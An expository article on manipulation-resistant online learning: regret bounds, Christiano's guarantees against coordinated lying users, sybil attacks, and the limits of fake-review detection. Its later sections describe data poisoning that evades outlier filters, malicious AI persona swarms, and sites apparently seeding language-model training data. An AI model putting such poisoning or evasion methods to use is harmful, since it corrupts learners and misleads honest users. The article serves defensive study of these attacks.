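# Worst-case guarantees for learning algorithms attacked by many perfectly informed, coordinated manipulators

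## What goes wrong when a system learns from users who may lie?

Many online services choose what to show people by learning from what earlier users reported. A marketplace ranks merchants by their reviews, a film site suggests titles based on past ratings, and a search engine may treat clicks as votes. Some users have a motive to report falsely, because being recommended is worth money. Manipulation-resistant online learning is the study of algorithms that limit how much such users can harm honest ones, even if the liars are many, know the algorithm and act together.

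The subject takes its name from Paul Christiano's *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), which introduces the problem with a marketplace designed to recommend merchants whom buyers will review well. A crooked merchant pays some users for glowing reviews. The marketplace may eventually recommend that merchant, and this counts as a success by the marketplace's own measure, because the merchant does get good reviews. Users who buy from the merchant and review honestly are worse off.

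The usual mathematical guarantee for a learning algorithm can hold throughout this story and still protect nobody, so the failure need not come from careless engineering.

### Learning in rounds

Much of machine learning theory concerns batch learning, in which an algorithm learns a rule from a fixed set of examples and applies it to new cases, assuming that these come from the same source. That assumption fails when people respond to the algorithm. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of spammers, who change their messages to get past the filter. Online learning does not make this assumption. In each round, the algorithm, called the learner, makes a choice, gets a result, and adjusts before choosing again.

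In the version relevant here, the learner has M "experts" and follows one of them in each round. An expert is any fixed source of advice, such as the rule "recommend the cheapest merchant" or "always recommend merchant A", and it need not be a person or have any expertise. After each round, every expert receives a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (terrible), which measures how badly its advice would have turned out.

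No algorithm can guarantee a small total loss, because all the experts might be useless. It can aim for small regret, which is the gap between its own total loss and that of the single expert who turned out best:

regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x)

Here xₜ is the expert the learner followed in round t, ℓₜ(x) is the loss of expert x in that round, and the sums run over all T rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the learner does about as well as if it had followed the best expert from the start.

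In this setting, the learner sees the loss of every expert after each round. That makes it easier in one respect than a real marketplace, where a buyer reports only on the merchant they used. The harder case is called "bandit" feedback, after the slot machine. The easier case is enough for now, because lying already causes trouble there.

### The multiplicative-weights rule

A short rule achieves small regret, and people in machine learning, optimisation and game theory have each discovered some form of it. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Once the losses are in, the learner updates every weight:

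w(x) ← w(x) · (1 − η · ℓ(x))

The number η is the learning rate, which is at most one half. Suppose there are two experts, "recommend A" and "recommend B", and η is 0.1. In the first round, A has a loss of 1 and B has a loss of 0. A's weight drops to 0.9 while B's stays at 1, so the chance of recommending A falls only slightly, from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. After ten such rounds, A's weight is about 0.35 and its chance is about 26%.

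The learner chooses at random because this removes a factor of two from its mistake bound. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, note that a learner without randomness may make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and that no deterministic algorithm can avoid this.

Their proof of the regret bound is short, and it comes from estimating the total weight of all the experts in two ways. The total starts at M, and in each round it shrinks by a factor of 1 − η times the learner's expected loss. After T rounds it is therefore at most M·exp(−ηL), where L is the learner's total expected loss. But the total can never be less than the weight of the best expert alone, which is at least (1 − η) raised to the power L*, where L* is that expert's total loss. Putting the two estimates together and taking logarithms gives

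L − L* ≤ ηT + (ln M)/η.

A large η makes the first term large, and a small η makes the second term large. Setting η to √(ln M / T) balances them, and the regret is then at most 2√(T ln M). With ten experts, this bound is about 303 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round, and it falls to 0.003 per round over a million rounds. A closely related algorithm called Hedge, which multiplies weights by exp(−η · loss), lowers the bound to √(2T ln M).

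In general, no learner can guarantee that the gap between its total loss and the best expert's will be of lower order than √(T log M). If the loss in each of T rounds is a coin flip, any learner has an expected total loss of T/2, while Seldin calculates that the luckiest of M experts will have a total loss about √(½ T ln M) lower.

The proof holds for arbitrary losses, and Arora and colleagues point out that the losses may even depend on the learner's current weights. The theorem therefore covers an adversary who chooses the losses. A manipulator (a user, or an account run by an attacker, whose reports may be anything) poses a different problem, because such a user changes only the losses reported to the learner, not the losses themselves. The theorem bounds only the total of the reported losses, including any false reports.

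### Why pooling everyone's reports fails

Take a marketplace with two merchants and 100 users. Ninety are honest, and they report a loss of 0.5 for merchant A and 0.6 for merchant B. The other ten work for B, and they report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B. If the learner pools the reports, the averages are

- A: (90 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.55
- B: (90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 0.54

so the learner comes to favour B, which is worse for every honest user.

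The regret bound nearly forces this outcome. If users arrive in random order for a million rounds, a learner with two experts can have a total reported loss at most 2√(1,000,000 × ln 2), or about 1,665, above that of always recommending B. Each recommendation of A adds 0.01 to the reported total on average, so the learner can recommend A at most about 166,500 times, or one round in six. It recommends B in the rest. Honest users make nine tenths of the decisions and lose an extra 0.1 each time they get B, so as a group they end up at least about 75,000 worse off than if the marketplace had always recommended A. An algorithm with a tighter regret bound would leave them even worse off, because it would recommend B more consistently. The learner meets its formal objective, but the guarantee no longer protects the honest users it was supposed to help.

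Nine manipulators out of a hundred users would have failed to reverse the order here (0.545 for A against 0.546 for B). In general, if honest users prefer A by a gap g, manipulators can reverse the order once their share α of all users exceeds g/(1 + g). That is about 9% of users for a gap of 0.1 and about 1% for a gap of 0.01. This is consistent with Christiano's remark in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (2016) that naive pooling is vulnerable even to a vanishingly small share of manipulators.

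The same algebra also limits the damage manipulators can do under pooling. A share α of manipulators cannot hide a gap wider than α/(1 − α), so if they make up 1% of users, honest users lose at most about 0.01 per decision. This loss recurs at every decision and never shrinks, whereas ordinary regret per decision shrinks as data accumulate. The limit also helps only when α is small, because manipulators who file half of the reports can hide any gap.

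Where accounts are free, attackers could plausibly submit half of the reports, because one attacker can open a great many accounts. Each of these fake identities is called a sybil. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

Real recommenders are usually more refined than a plain average. Many use collaborative filtering, which recommends to each user the products that similar users like. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, found that the common nearest-neighbour versions can still be highly susceptible to manipulation, though some other designs held up relatively well. Van Roy and Yan recall that in 2002 somebody manipulated Amazon's system so that it recommended a gay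 sex manual to people who looked at a spiritual guide by a well-known evangelist. That was perhaps a prank, but manipulation can also be commercial. Resnick and Sami report in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* that a side market grew up around the news site Digg, where people could pay to have their articles rated highly.

### Learning alone is safe but slow

A simple way to make lying pointless is to run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each user and let each copy learn only from that user's reports. A manipulator can then spoil only their own recommendations.

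The price is speed. Let each user make k decisions. Christiano compares the regret of a typical user under two arrangements:

- learning alone: of order √(k log M)
- sharing data within a group H of honest users who know each other: of order √(k log M / |H|)

where |H| is the number of people in the group. Some numbers show how far apart these are. With a hundred experts, the bound 2√(k ln M) for a lone user is larger than k itself until k reaches 19, so for the first 18 decisions it rules out nothing. Getting the guaranteed regret down to 0.1 per decision takes about 1,840 decisions. Few people buy that many things from one marketplace. Nine hundred honest users who shared their data would need the same 1,840 decisions between them, or about two each.

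When one expert is nearly always right, a user learning alone makes about log M bad choices before settling on that expert. A group that pools its data makes about that many in total, so in a large group the typical member makes almost none.

The aim is to get the speed of pooling without its vulnerability to lies, but the learner doesn't know which users are honest. If it did, it could run multiplicative weights on their reports alone. The algorithms in this literature are designed to come close to that result without knowing who is honest. The literature also defines success differently, calling an algorithm manipulation-resistant if it has a proved bound on the regret of the honest users alone, whatever everybody else reports.

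### Where the programme came from

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami, of the University of Michigan's School of Information, were early to ask for a proof of this kind. Their method in *The influence limiter* (2007) caps how far each rater can move a prediction and raises the cap as the rater proves helpful, whereas much of the work on fake ratings at the time tried to tell attackers' profiles from honest ones. Their guarantee needs no assumption about what share of the raters is honest, unlike those that rely on an honest majority. A 2008 paper showed that this protection unavoidably loses some useful information.

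Resnick and Sami treated the damage an attacker can do separately from the honest information the system discards to defend itself. They prioritized limiting the damage, reasoning that attackers have no incentive to attack if they can achieve little. Research on online learning usually combines both into a single measure, regret, which rises when the learner relies on false information or ignores true information. Christiano's work follows this approach.

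This line of work began with reputation systems, which gather feedback about participants' past behavior and pass it on to others. The definition goes back to Resnick and colleagues, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) still starts its survey of the field from it. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) considers users who must decide whether to deal with one another. It gives a protocol under which the honest users do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones, even when the dishonest users are a large majority and coordinate their attack. The 2016 paper extended the idea to prediction with expert advice, the problem described above, which according to Christiano nobody had yet studied with many users.

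Christiano's 2017 dissertation brings these results together. It also covers the harder case in which users report only on the choice actually made, and shows how knowing which users are friends can tighten the bounds. Christiano cites the influence limiter among earlier defences against sybils and writes that these defences give no non-trivial statistical bounds in any of the settings he considers.

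## What are the manipulators assumed to know and do?

To prove anything about manipulators, one must first say exactly what they can see and what they can change. Christiano's dissertation does this with the same kind of game as before, except that each round now belongs to one user:

1. A user uₜ turns up, and the learner finds out who it is.
2. Nature fixes this user's loss ℓₜ(x) for every expert x.
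3. The learner picks an expert xₜ, usually by a random draw.
4. The user suffers the loss ℓₜ(xₜ) and files a report, and the learner updates.

"Nature" is the customary name for whatever sets the losses, and it need not be benign. It can include, for example, a crooked merchant who cheats some buyers and not others. Honest users report their true losses for every expert, while manipulators report whatever losses suit them. Christiano (2016) describes these reports as lists on a public bulletin board that everyone can read in later rounds.

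Let H be any group of honest users. Two totals describe how they fare:

L(H) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ), over the rounds in which the active user belongs to H

OPT(H) = minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x), over the same rounds

L(H) is the group's loss, and OPT(H) is the loss it would have had if all its members had followed the one expert who turned out best for them. The regret of H is L(H) − OPT(H).

Neither total includes the manipulators' rounds, because their reports can hide honest users' losses. In the marketplace from the previous section, the ten manipulators' reports made merchant B look better overall, although every honest user did worse with it. A learner that minimizes total reported loss will favour B, which a learner with small regret for H cannot keep doing.

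The example also shows why the learner needs to be told who is active. With that information, it can send the ninety honest users to A and the ten manipulators to B, the merchant they praised, so H has no regret.

### What the manipulators may do

The dissertation describes its attackers as "perfectly informed and coordinated", but its mathematics does not treat information or coordination separately. The theorems on expert advice hold for every sequence of users and reports, so they cover even the worst sequence that attackers could produce, however much they know and however well they plan.

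The manipulators may know the full algorithm and every earlier report, and may have computed the exact probabilities of the learner's next choice. In the expert-advice problem, knowing which experts the learner picked earlier wouldn't help them further, because the learner's weights depend on the reports and the probabilities, not on the picks.

The manipulators may also follow a shared plan and change it at any time in response to what the learner does. Of ten accounts paid by merchant B, three could praise B, three could attack A, and the other four could write accurate reviews of unrelated shops until they are needed. The bound is the same for these ten as for ten manipulators who act independently.

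Manipulators can also be patient. An account might report truthfully for years to earn the learner's trust, then exploit that trust in a single campaign. This can do real damage, but the total is limited. In the simplest setting, the extra regret of an average user over k decisions is of order √(kα), where α is the fraction of users who are manipulators. Ignoring the constant factor, if a tenth of users are manipulators, the extra regret is about 3.2 over 100 decisions and about 32 over 10,000, so it falls from 0.03 to 0.003 per decision. This bound holds however the manipulators time their lies, even after a long period of truthful reports.

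Finally, manipulators may outnumber everyone else. Christiano's 2016 conference paper on reputation allows "a supermajority of malicious users". The guarantee can still hold because of how it treats groups, as explained below.

### What they cannot do

The manipulators may know the probabilities with which the learner chooses each expert, but not which expert it will draw. If they knew the draw and also controlled the true losses of two experts, they could in each round give a loss of 1 to the expert about to be chosen and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner would have lost T and the better expert at most T/2, so no algorithm could avoid a regret of at least T/2. This cannot happen because nature fixes the losses before the draw. A merchant can still decide to cheat every customer, since that decision is part of the merchant's loss from the start.

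A manipulator also cannot file a report in an honest user's name. Christiano's 2014 paper assumes verifiable identities, messages that reach everyone, and a shared source of random numbers, and notes that a trusted central party could replace all three. An ordinary website with logins is such a party. If an attacker steals a password and takes over an account, its owner drops out of H and loses the protection. The guarantee still holds for everyone who remains in H, but the number of manipulators goes up by one.

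Manipulators may open new accounts, but each one counts as another user and raises the bound. The 2014 paper says its bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker who can create many accounts. How much extra accounts cost, and whether a system can make them expensive, are questions for later.

It is less clear how many reports each account may file. Christiano's dissertation concludes that the damage depends on the number of malicious users, not on how much malicious data they produce. This is true of the version that treats each user separately, where the bound counts only rounds with an honest user, but some of the other bounds count all rounds. According to the 2014 paper, this matters when dishonest users can invent many transactions among themselves, because each one loosens the guarantee slightly.

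The guarantees also depend on the honest users, who must report truthfully even when this is against their interests. In the 2014 protocol, where users trade favours and settle up afterwards, an honest user could gain in the short run by understating how well a deal went. Christiano sketches an argument that no protocol with the same guarantee can entirely remove this incentive. The reports must also arrive one at a time, each before the next decision. If many deals happen at once, the protocol's regret grows at least in proportion to their number.

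### One guarantee for every group

So far H has meant the honest users, but the bound holds for every subset of users at the same time, so nobody has to specify who is honest. The algorithm never receives a definition of honesty or tries to find the right subset. The theorem bounds the losses that the members of a subset report. Honesty matters only for interpreting the result. If the members told the truth, the bound also applies to their real losses.

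The algorithm can survive a dishonest majority because it can answer each user separately. Suppose 60 users report that A is good and B is bad, and 40 report the opposite. The 60 could be honest and the 40 hired, or the other way round. The reports are identical in both cases, so a system that has to give everyone the same answer must fail the honest users in one of them. A learner that can answer users separately can learn to give each group what it says it likes, which serves the honest users in both cases. The hired accounts also get what they say they like, but this does no harm.

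The same reasoning covers honest people who simply disagree. If some buyers care about price and others about delivery time, each group is an H with its own best expert. Christiano's 2016 paper works this out for m groups, without telling the learner who belongs to which. The total regret is then of order

√(T · (m log M + N log m))

apart from a small extra term, where N is the number of users and M the number of experts. The first part is the cost of finding a good expert for each of the m groups, which the users share. The second is the cost to each user of finding out which of those m experts suits them. When N is large the second part dominates, so a user faces a problem with m options in place of M. With four groups and 10,000 experts, log M is about 9.2 and log m about 1.4. If the hidden constants were equal, users would need between six and seven times fewer decisions each than if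 they learned alone.

The algorithm meets the bound for both small and large groups, so there is no need to choose one for the analysis. The best expert for a small group of like-minded people suits its members better, while a large group spreads the burden of learning over more people. Each user benefits from whichever group gives the stronger guarantee. A user whose tastes nobody shares benefits little and has to learn more or less alone.

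### How other models limit the attacker

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recounts that security researchers have often sorted attacks on reputation systems by the component they target. But a proof depends on what the attacker wants and how much the defender assumes about everyone else.

Random error is the mildest case. If the ten bad users in the marketplace were careless rather than corrupt, and tossed a coin to report 0 or 1 for each merchant, A would score 0.50 on average and B would score 0.59, preserving the honest order. Errors unrelated to the merchants shrink the gap between them, here from 0.10 to 0.09, but do not reverse it, and more data will reveal it. Lies are more dangerous because they all favor the same merchant.

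Work on strategic classification assumes that users manipulate their data to get a better decision. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) gives the example of loan applicants who open several credit cards to raise their credit scores without becoming more likely to repay. Each applicant sees the lender's rule and makes the easiest change that gets them accepted, if acceptance is worth the effort. The changes open to an applicant are limited, and the difficulty of learning depends on Δ, the largest number of alternative profiles within one step of any profile. When one of M candidate rules is perfect, a standard method called halving makes at most about log M mistakes if applicants don't manipulate their profiles, but it may make a mistake in every round if they do. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes, and the paper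 gives one that makes at most on the order of Δ ln M.

These applicants change how they look to the system to get a better result for themselves, whereas Christiano's manipulators use feedback to change what other people get. Randomness also plays a different role. Regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if applicants respond to the lender's published probabilities before the draw, but a learner can make the regret per round shrink to zero if they respond after seeing the rule that was drawn. Showing applicants the draw therefore helps the learner here, provided that whoever chooses the next applicant has not seen it.

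In a setting closer to the marketplace, users lie about their preferences to pull a shared model towards their own views. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study one such user, who knows everything the others have reported. Their system limits how hard any one user can pull on the model, and they prove that under certain conditions a user gains little by lying. This attacker is as well informed as Christiano's but acts alone, so the result does not directly cover coalitions.

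Modelling participants' motives is useful because a system can then be designed to change them. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) found that participants who train a model together can have an incentive to distort their contributions so strongly that learning fails, and they designed incentives that restore nearly the quality of full cooperation. *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* deals with free-riders, who use other people's findings without contributing their own, and gives rules under which free-riding is never part of a stable outcome. Both approaches depend on participants caring about the system's rewards and penalties, and a reviewer whom a merchant pays in cash may not. Christiano's guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, so it is safer when motives are unknown, but it is weaker than a guarantee that can rely on known motives.

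Other research, on what computer scientists call Byzantine faults, allows arbitrary behaviour but limits how much of it there is. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that this research usually assumes the vast majority of participants are honest, which justifies throwing out reports that look extreme. They object that throwing out these reports can silence minorities in a dispute over values, and that the assumption fails if most users have a reason to lie. Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid in a system that trains a single model for everyone, as the example of the 60 and the 40 illustrates.

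*Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2005) has the model most similar to Christiano's, and helped inspire it. Its users also choose among products whose quality changes over time, some users lie in arbitrary ways, and the honest ones fall into groups with different tastes. But it assumes that a constant fraction of users are honest, and that members of a group expect the same quality if they try the same product at the same time. These assumptions allow fast learning from very little feedback, since each user observes only the product they chose.

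Christiano objects that a hostile merchant could easily break the condition of equal quality, for example by treating some customers well and others badly. But he also proves that without this condition, when users report only on the merchant they tried, there are cases with S merchants in which a large group of honest users has suffered heavy losses after each user has made S/2 decisions, even though one merchant would have served them all perfectly. A marketplace that can enforce equal treatment of customers would therefore have good reason to use Awerbuch and Kleinberg's assumption.

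Even so, the model must include some hostile behaviour from the start. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) notes that earlier methods for sharing recommendations assumed every participant was honest, and shows that one malicious participant is enough to eliminate the guaranteed benefit of collaborating.

### How closely do real manipulators fit?

Coordination is the easiest of the assumptions to defend. The side market in votes on Digg was an early case, and organised campaigns have since grown more varied. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes African information campaigns in which coordinated fake accounts work alongside paid influencers, political consultancies, imitation news outlets and locally recruited operators. These people share a plan, though presumably not a perfect one. Fake accounts are also plentiful. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite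 a report that Facebook removed 15 billion of them within two years. This shows that they were cheap to make, but not how many escaped removal or acted together.

AI could make real attackers more like those assumed in the theory. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt in real time with little human oversight. They expect that one adversary could run thousands of such personas, embed them in communities for long periods, and test millions of small variations to see which work. These abilities match the list above quite well. A swarm can learn how a recommender responds by experimenting on it, without reading its code. If so, the assumption that manipulators are perfectly informed exaggerates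 an ability that real attackers could have.

Most of this is still a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues separate what people have documented from what they project. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* uses the word "swarm" only for systems with some autonomy, not for simple botnets or sets of invented personas that human operators still largely direct. A campaign can therefore use AI to write its posts without being a swarm.

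During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, one percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But the operation tried to persuade people, so its results are weak evidence of how easily someone could mislead a learning algorithm. A network of pro-Kremlin sites called "Pravda" is more relevant because it seems to target the learner directly. It duplicates articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, which suggests to Schroeder and colleagues that the articles are meant mainly for the software that gathers training text for language models.

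Some of the assumptions surely overstate what attackers can do. Real manipulators do not see every honest user's report or the exact probabilities of the next recommendation. Coordination costs money, hired reviewers are careless, and few businesses will wait years for a return. Most manipulators also want profit and would stop once an attack became unprofitable, whereas the worst case includes attackers who will accept any loss to do harm.

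In another respect, the model is too favourable to the defender, because it takes honest users' judgements as given and real manipulators influence those too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that many seemingly independent accounts can create a false impression of consensus, and that people adjust their opinions to what they think others believe. If fake reviews persuade an honest buyer that a mediocre product is good, the buyer's own report will be sincere but wrong. The guarantee still holds for the losses this buyer reports, but those are no longer the losses a designer cares about. This matters less when users report whether a parcel arrived than when they rate a film or a news story.

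A designer may still want the pessimistic assumptions. Attackers' coordination and patience are hard to measure from outside, and both can increase after a system launches. A proof that already assumes them remains valid when that happens. It also lets engineers build the algorithm into a larger system without rechecking which attacks it can withstand. And when there are no manipulators, Christiano's algorithms need about as much data as ordinary ones.

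A bound that holds against the worst attacker may be too weak to be useful against the usual one. In the 2014 paper's example of users who trade favours, Christiano estimated that better bounds might cut the number of interactions each user needs from tens of thousands to hundreds, but he added that the protocol might do better in practice than its bound. Few people have tens of thousands of dealings on any one site, so the protocol's existing proof, though correct, gave most users no useful assurance.

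## Why not find the manipulators by how they behave?

Most online services try to identify manipulators and discard what they report. They rely on behavioural cues, such as the wording of a review, the age of an account or a burst of ratings in a single afternoon. The worst-case model leaves out these cues because its learner's only inputs are which users are active and what losses each user reports.

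### How detection works

One common tool is a classifier. Engineers collect reviews they know to be fake and reviews they believe to be genuine, turn each into a list of features, and fit a rule that gives every new review a suspicion score. Amazon says its models analyse thousands of data points, including links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history.

An outlier test does not need labelled fakes. It measures how far each report is from typical and discards the most unusual ones, perhaps 5% of each category. A report may count as typical if it is close to the average, close to several other reports, or easy to predict for a model trained on all the data. The test's weakness is that it has to learn what is typical from data that already contain the fakes.

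Systems that detect manipulation of recommenders often look at a user's whole rating profile. Film fans tend to spread their ratings over popular and obscure titles in a recognizable pattern, whereas an account opened to promote one film may have chosen its other ratings at random.

Each of these methods produces a score, and the platform must decide what to do with it. At Amazon, software screens every review before publication and posts the vast majority at once. The company blocks or removes reviews it is confident are fake, and may also close the account or sue. Doubtful cases go to human investigators. A gentler option is to keep a suspicious report but give it less weight. A stricter threshold catches more fakes but also more honest people.

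### What detection achieves

The review site Trustpilot (2026) reported removing 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) gives the total number submitted. The Italian news agency 9colonne gives the figures for 2024, and the technology site Digit.fyi gives those for 2020, when Trustpilot counted "fake or harmful" reviews together.

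| Year | Reviews submitted | Removed | Share removed | Share of removals made by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39 million | 2.2 million | 5.7% | about 70% |
| 2024 | 61 million | 4.5 million | 7.4% | 90% |
| 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | over 90% |

Amazon works on a larger scale. It blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022 and more than 275 million in 2024. Its *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives the 2025 figure as "hundreds of millions".

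These are the companies' own counts, and they cover only the fakes the companies caught. Trustpilot's removals grew by 73% between 2024 and 2025 while submissions grew by 15%, which could mean better detection, more fakes or both. The 90% in the table is the software's share of the reviews Trustpilot removed, and nobody knows what share of all fakes the software catches.

Some fake reviews certainly get past automated screening, as the British consumer group Which? found when it bought some in an undercover test. Two accounts posted the same French text within two days of each other, saying that both the company and its reviews were fake. Even so, screening has blocked hundreds of millions of reviews, and a shopper on a site without it would presumably be much worse off.

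Detection can also raise an attacker's costs even when every fake gets through. In the earlier marketplace, where 90 honest users reported losses of 0.5 for merchant A and 0.6 for merchant B, ten hired accounts were enough to put B ahead. If the marketplace discards any report more than 0.3 away from the merchant's median, the hired accounts can report at most 0.8 for A and at least 0.3 for B, and it takes 19 of them to put B ahead. The filter nearly doubles the number of accounts needed without catching any of them. A filter that removes nine out of ten fakes raises the cost further, because a merchant must buy ten reviews for each one that stays up.

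Cues are also valuable because honest users can suffer large losses while a protocol gathers evidence from outcomes. Christiano proved in 2014 that if a protocol learns only from how interactions turn out, honest users may together lose an amount of order √k for each dishonest user, over k interactions per user, before there is enough evidence to identify that user. This takes the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction as 1. A cue that identifies a dishonest account on its first day prevents that loss.

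### The argument against relying on it

Christiano's dissertation objects that nothing stops manipulators from building convincing identities or making false data look authentic. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A cue is correlated with manipulation, but manipulation does not require it. A false review from an old account in natural prose misleads the learner just as well.
2. A manipulator who knows the cues can imitate honest users and so avoid showing them.
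3. Manipulators have a motive to do this as soon as detection starts to cost them money.
4. So a detector's accuracy on past attacks is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next one.
5. A platform that relies on cues must therefore hide them, and secrecy becomes part of its defence.

Christiano concludes that the result is an arms race, with "no reason to expect the system designers to win in the long run".

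*PORE*, by Jia, Liu and colleagues, describes a "cat-and-mouse game" in which new attacks keep breaking the defences built against earlier ones. It proposes to end the game with recommenders that have proved limits on the damage an attack can do. Resnick and Sami, whose influence limits do not require classifying anyone, point out that it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from one who rates at random. A system that judges newcomers by their ratings will therefore be unsure about them for a long time.

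Christiano's practical example of the fifth step is Google, whose executives have insisted on keeping its ranking algorithms secret because manipulators might exploit them, rather than because a competitor might copy them. Engineers call this "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for the opposite principle, that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

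In the abstract of the 2016 paper on reputation, Christiano says that many of these systems have no protection beyond secret algorithms, low stakes and side information about who is malicious, and compares them to "pre-modern cryptography". For centuries people trusted a cipher until somebody broke it, then patched or replaced it. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker can see and do, then show that breaking the system would require solving a problem they have good reason to think is hard. Christiano wants learning algorithms to make the same transition.

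The comparison with a cipher is useful but imperfect. A cipher separates insiders from outsiders by a key, which its owner can replace if it leaks. A detector has no such key, only a secret rule, and the platform reveals a little of that rule each time it removes one fake review and leaves another up. Detection is therefore even weaker than the comparison suggests. A marketplace also has a harder task than a cipher because, as the earlier example of the 60 and the 40 users illustrated, reports alone cannot always show who is honest, however well the designers understand the problem.

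Secrecy also has some value, because an attacker who has to guess the rule will waste accounts finding it out. The objection applies to systems that fail once attackers know the rule, and experiments are needed to determine whether existing detectors fail in that way.

### Can people or software recognise an AI-written review?

The wording of a review used to be a promising way to spot fakes, because hired writers rushed and repeated themselves. But language models can now write fluent, varied reviews at almost no cost.

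In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 300 adults, chosen to represent the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity, to tell real product reviews from fake ones. The researchers used 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 generated by OpenAI's o1 model, which they prompted to include misspellings and other natural errors. Participants judged 50.8% correctly, about the same as chance. They were too sceptical of positive reviews and easily fooled by fake negative ones.

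Language models did no better as judges, and sometimes did worse. They tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

Other experiments on people had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles with 50–52% accuracy, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But it also cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day can recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. So the cues may still exist, even though most readers miss them.

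Software trained for the task can detect fake reviews, at least under favourable conditions. *An Optimized Machine Learning Classifier for Detecting Fake Reviews Using Extracted Features* (2025) reports 95.4% accuracy on 3,286 test reviews. The classifier wrongly flagged 90 of the 2,063 real reviews and missed 61 of the 1,223 fakes. Its training helps explain the gap between this result and the 51% in the other study. The classifier had learned from labelled examples in the same collection as its test reviews, whereas the other study's language models were general-purpose systems judging unfamiliar text. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people struggled but a specially trained model did well. They also cite research suggesting that such detectors may fail if they do not know which language model wrote the fakes. The fourth step of the argument applies here too, since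 high accuracy on known sources need not carry over to new ones.

A more basic problem with text as a cue is that an honest buyer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a sincere review, and a paid reviewer may write a false one by hand. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition and consumer regulator accused one provider of serving about 100 businesses with both AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers found on the messaging service Telegram. Even a perfect detector of AI text would have missed any reviews the paid reviewers wrote themselves.

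All these tests used only text. A platform also sees the account, the device and perhaps the purchase, so poor results from text do not show that platforms cannot detect manipulators. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems should depend on trustworthy proof of purchase.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Researchers can test this argument in a laboratory. If it is right, a detector should do well against attacks designed without that detector in mind and badly against attacks designed to evade it.

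In an early and influential study, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested filters for training data. An attacker adds false examples to the data from which a simple classifier learns, and the defender uses an outlier test to discard the most unusual examples before training on the rest. The five outlier tests they tried stopped every earlier attack in the experiments. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks that took the filters into account. By adding only 3% of false data, these attacks raised the classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% when it sorted emails into spam and legitimate mail, and from 12% to 29% when it sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

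Koh and colleagues showed that the filters can fail badly when an attacker coordinates the false examples, because each can look ordinary while together they mislead the classifier. The filters relied on the reasonable assumption that false data resembling honest data should do little harm, so that a harmful attacker would have to stand out, as in the marketplace example above. Outlier tests are suited to errors that arise independently, such as those from a faulty sensor, rather than to coordinated manipulation.

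Their attacker knew the training procedure, the honest data and even the examples on which the classifier would be tested. They granted it this knowledge on the principle that a defence should hold against an attacker who might have it. They studied only automatic filters, and noted that a human expert might still have found the false examples odd.

Detectors have improved since 2018, but the same pattern has recurred in recommenders. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, planted fake profiles in MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest profile. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Detectors that worked from a recommender's internal summary of each user scored between 0.94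 and 1.00 against several established kinds of attack, including AI-generated profiles, but averaged about 0.49 over eight runs against an attack adapted to resemble real users more closely.

They also proved why this had to happen. No detector that works from a summary of each user can beat chance if fake and honest profiles have the same summary. This proves the second step of the argument for any fixed set of features.

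The detectors gave little warning of the failure. Swarup and colleagues compared the probabilities their detector assigned with how often it was right. The average gap was 0.6 percentage points on the easiest attack and 37 points on the adapted one, so an operator who looked only at those probabilities could have kept trusting the detector.

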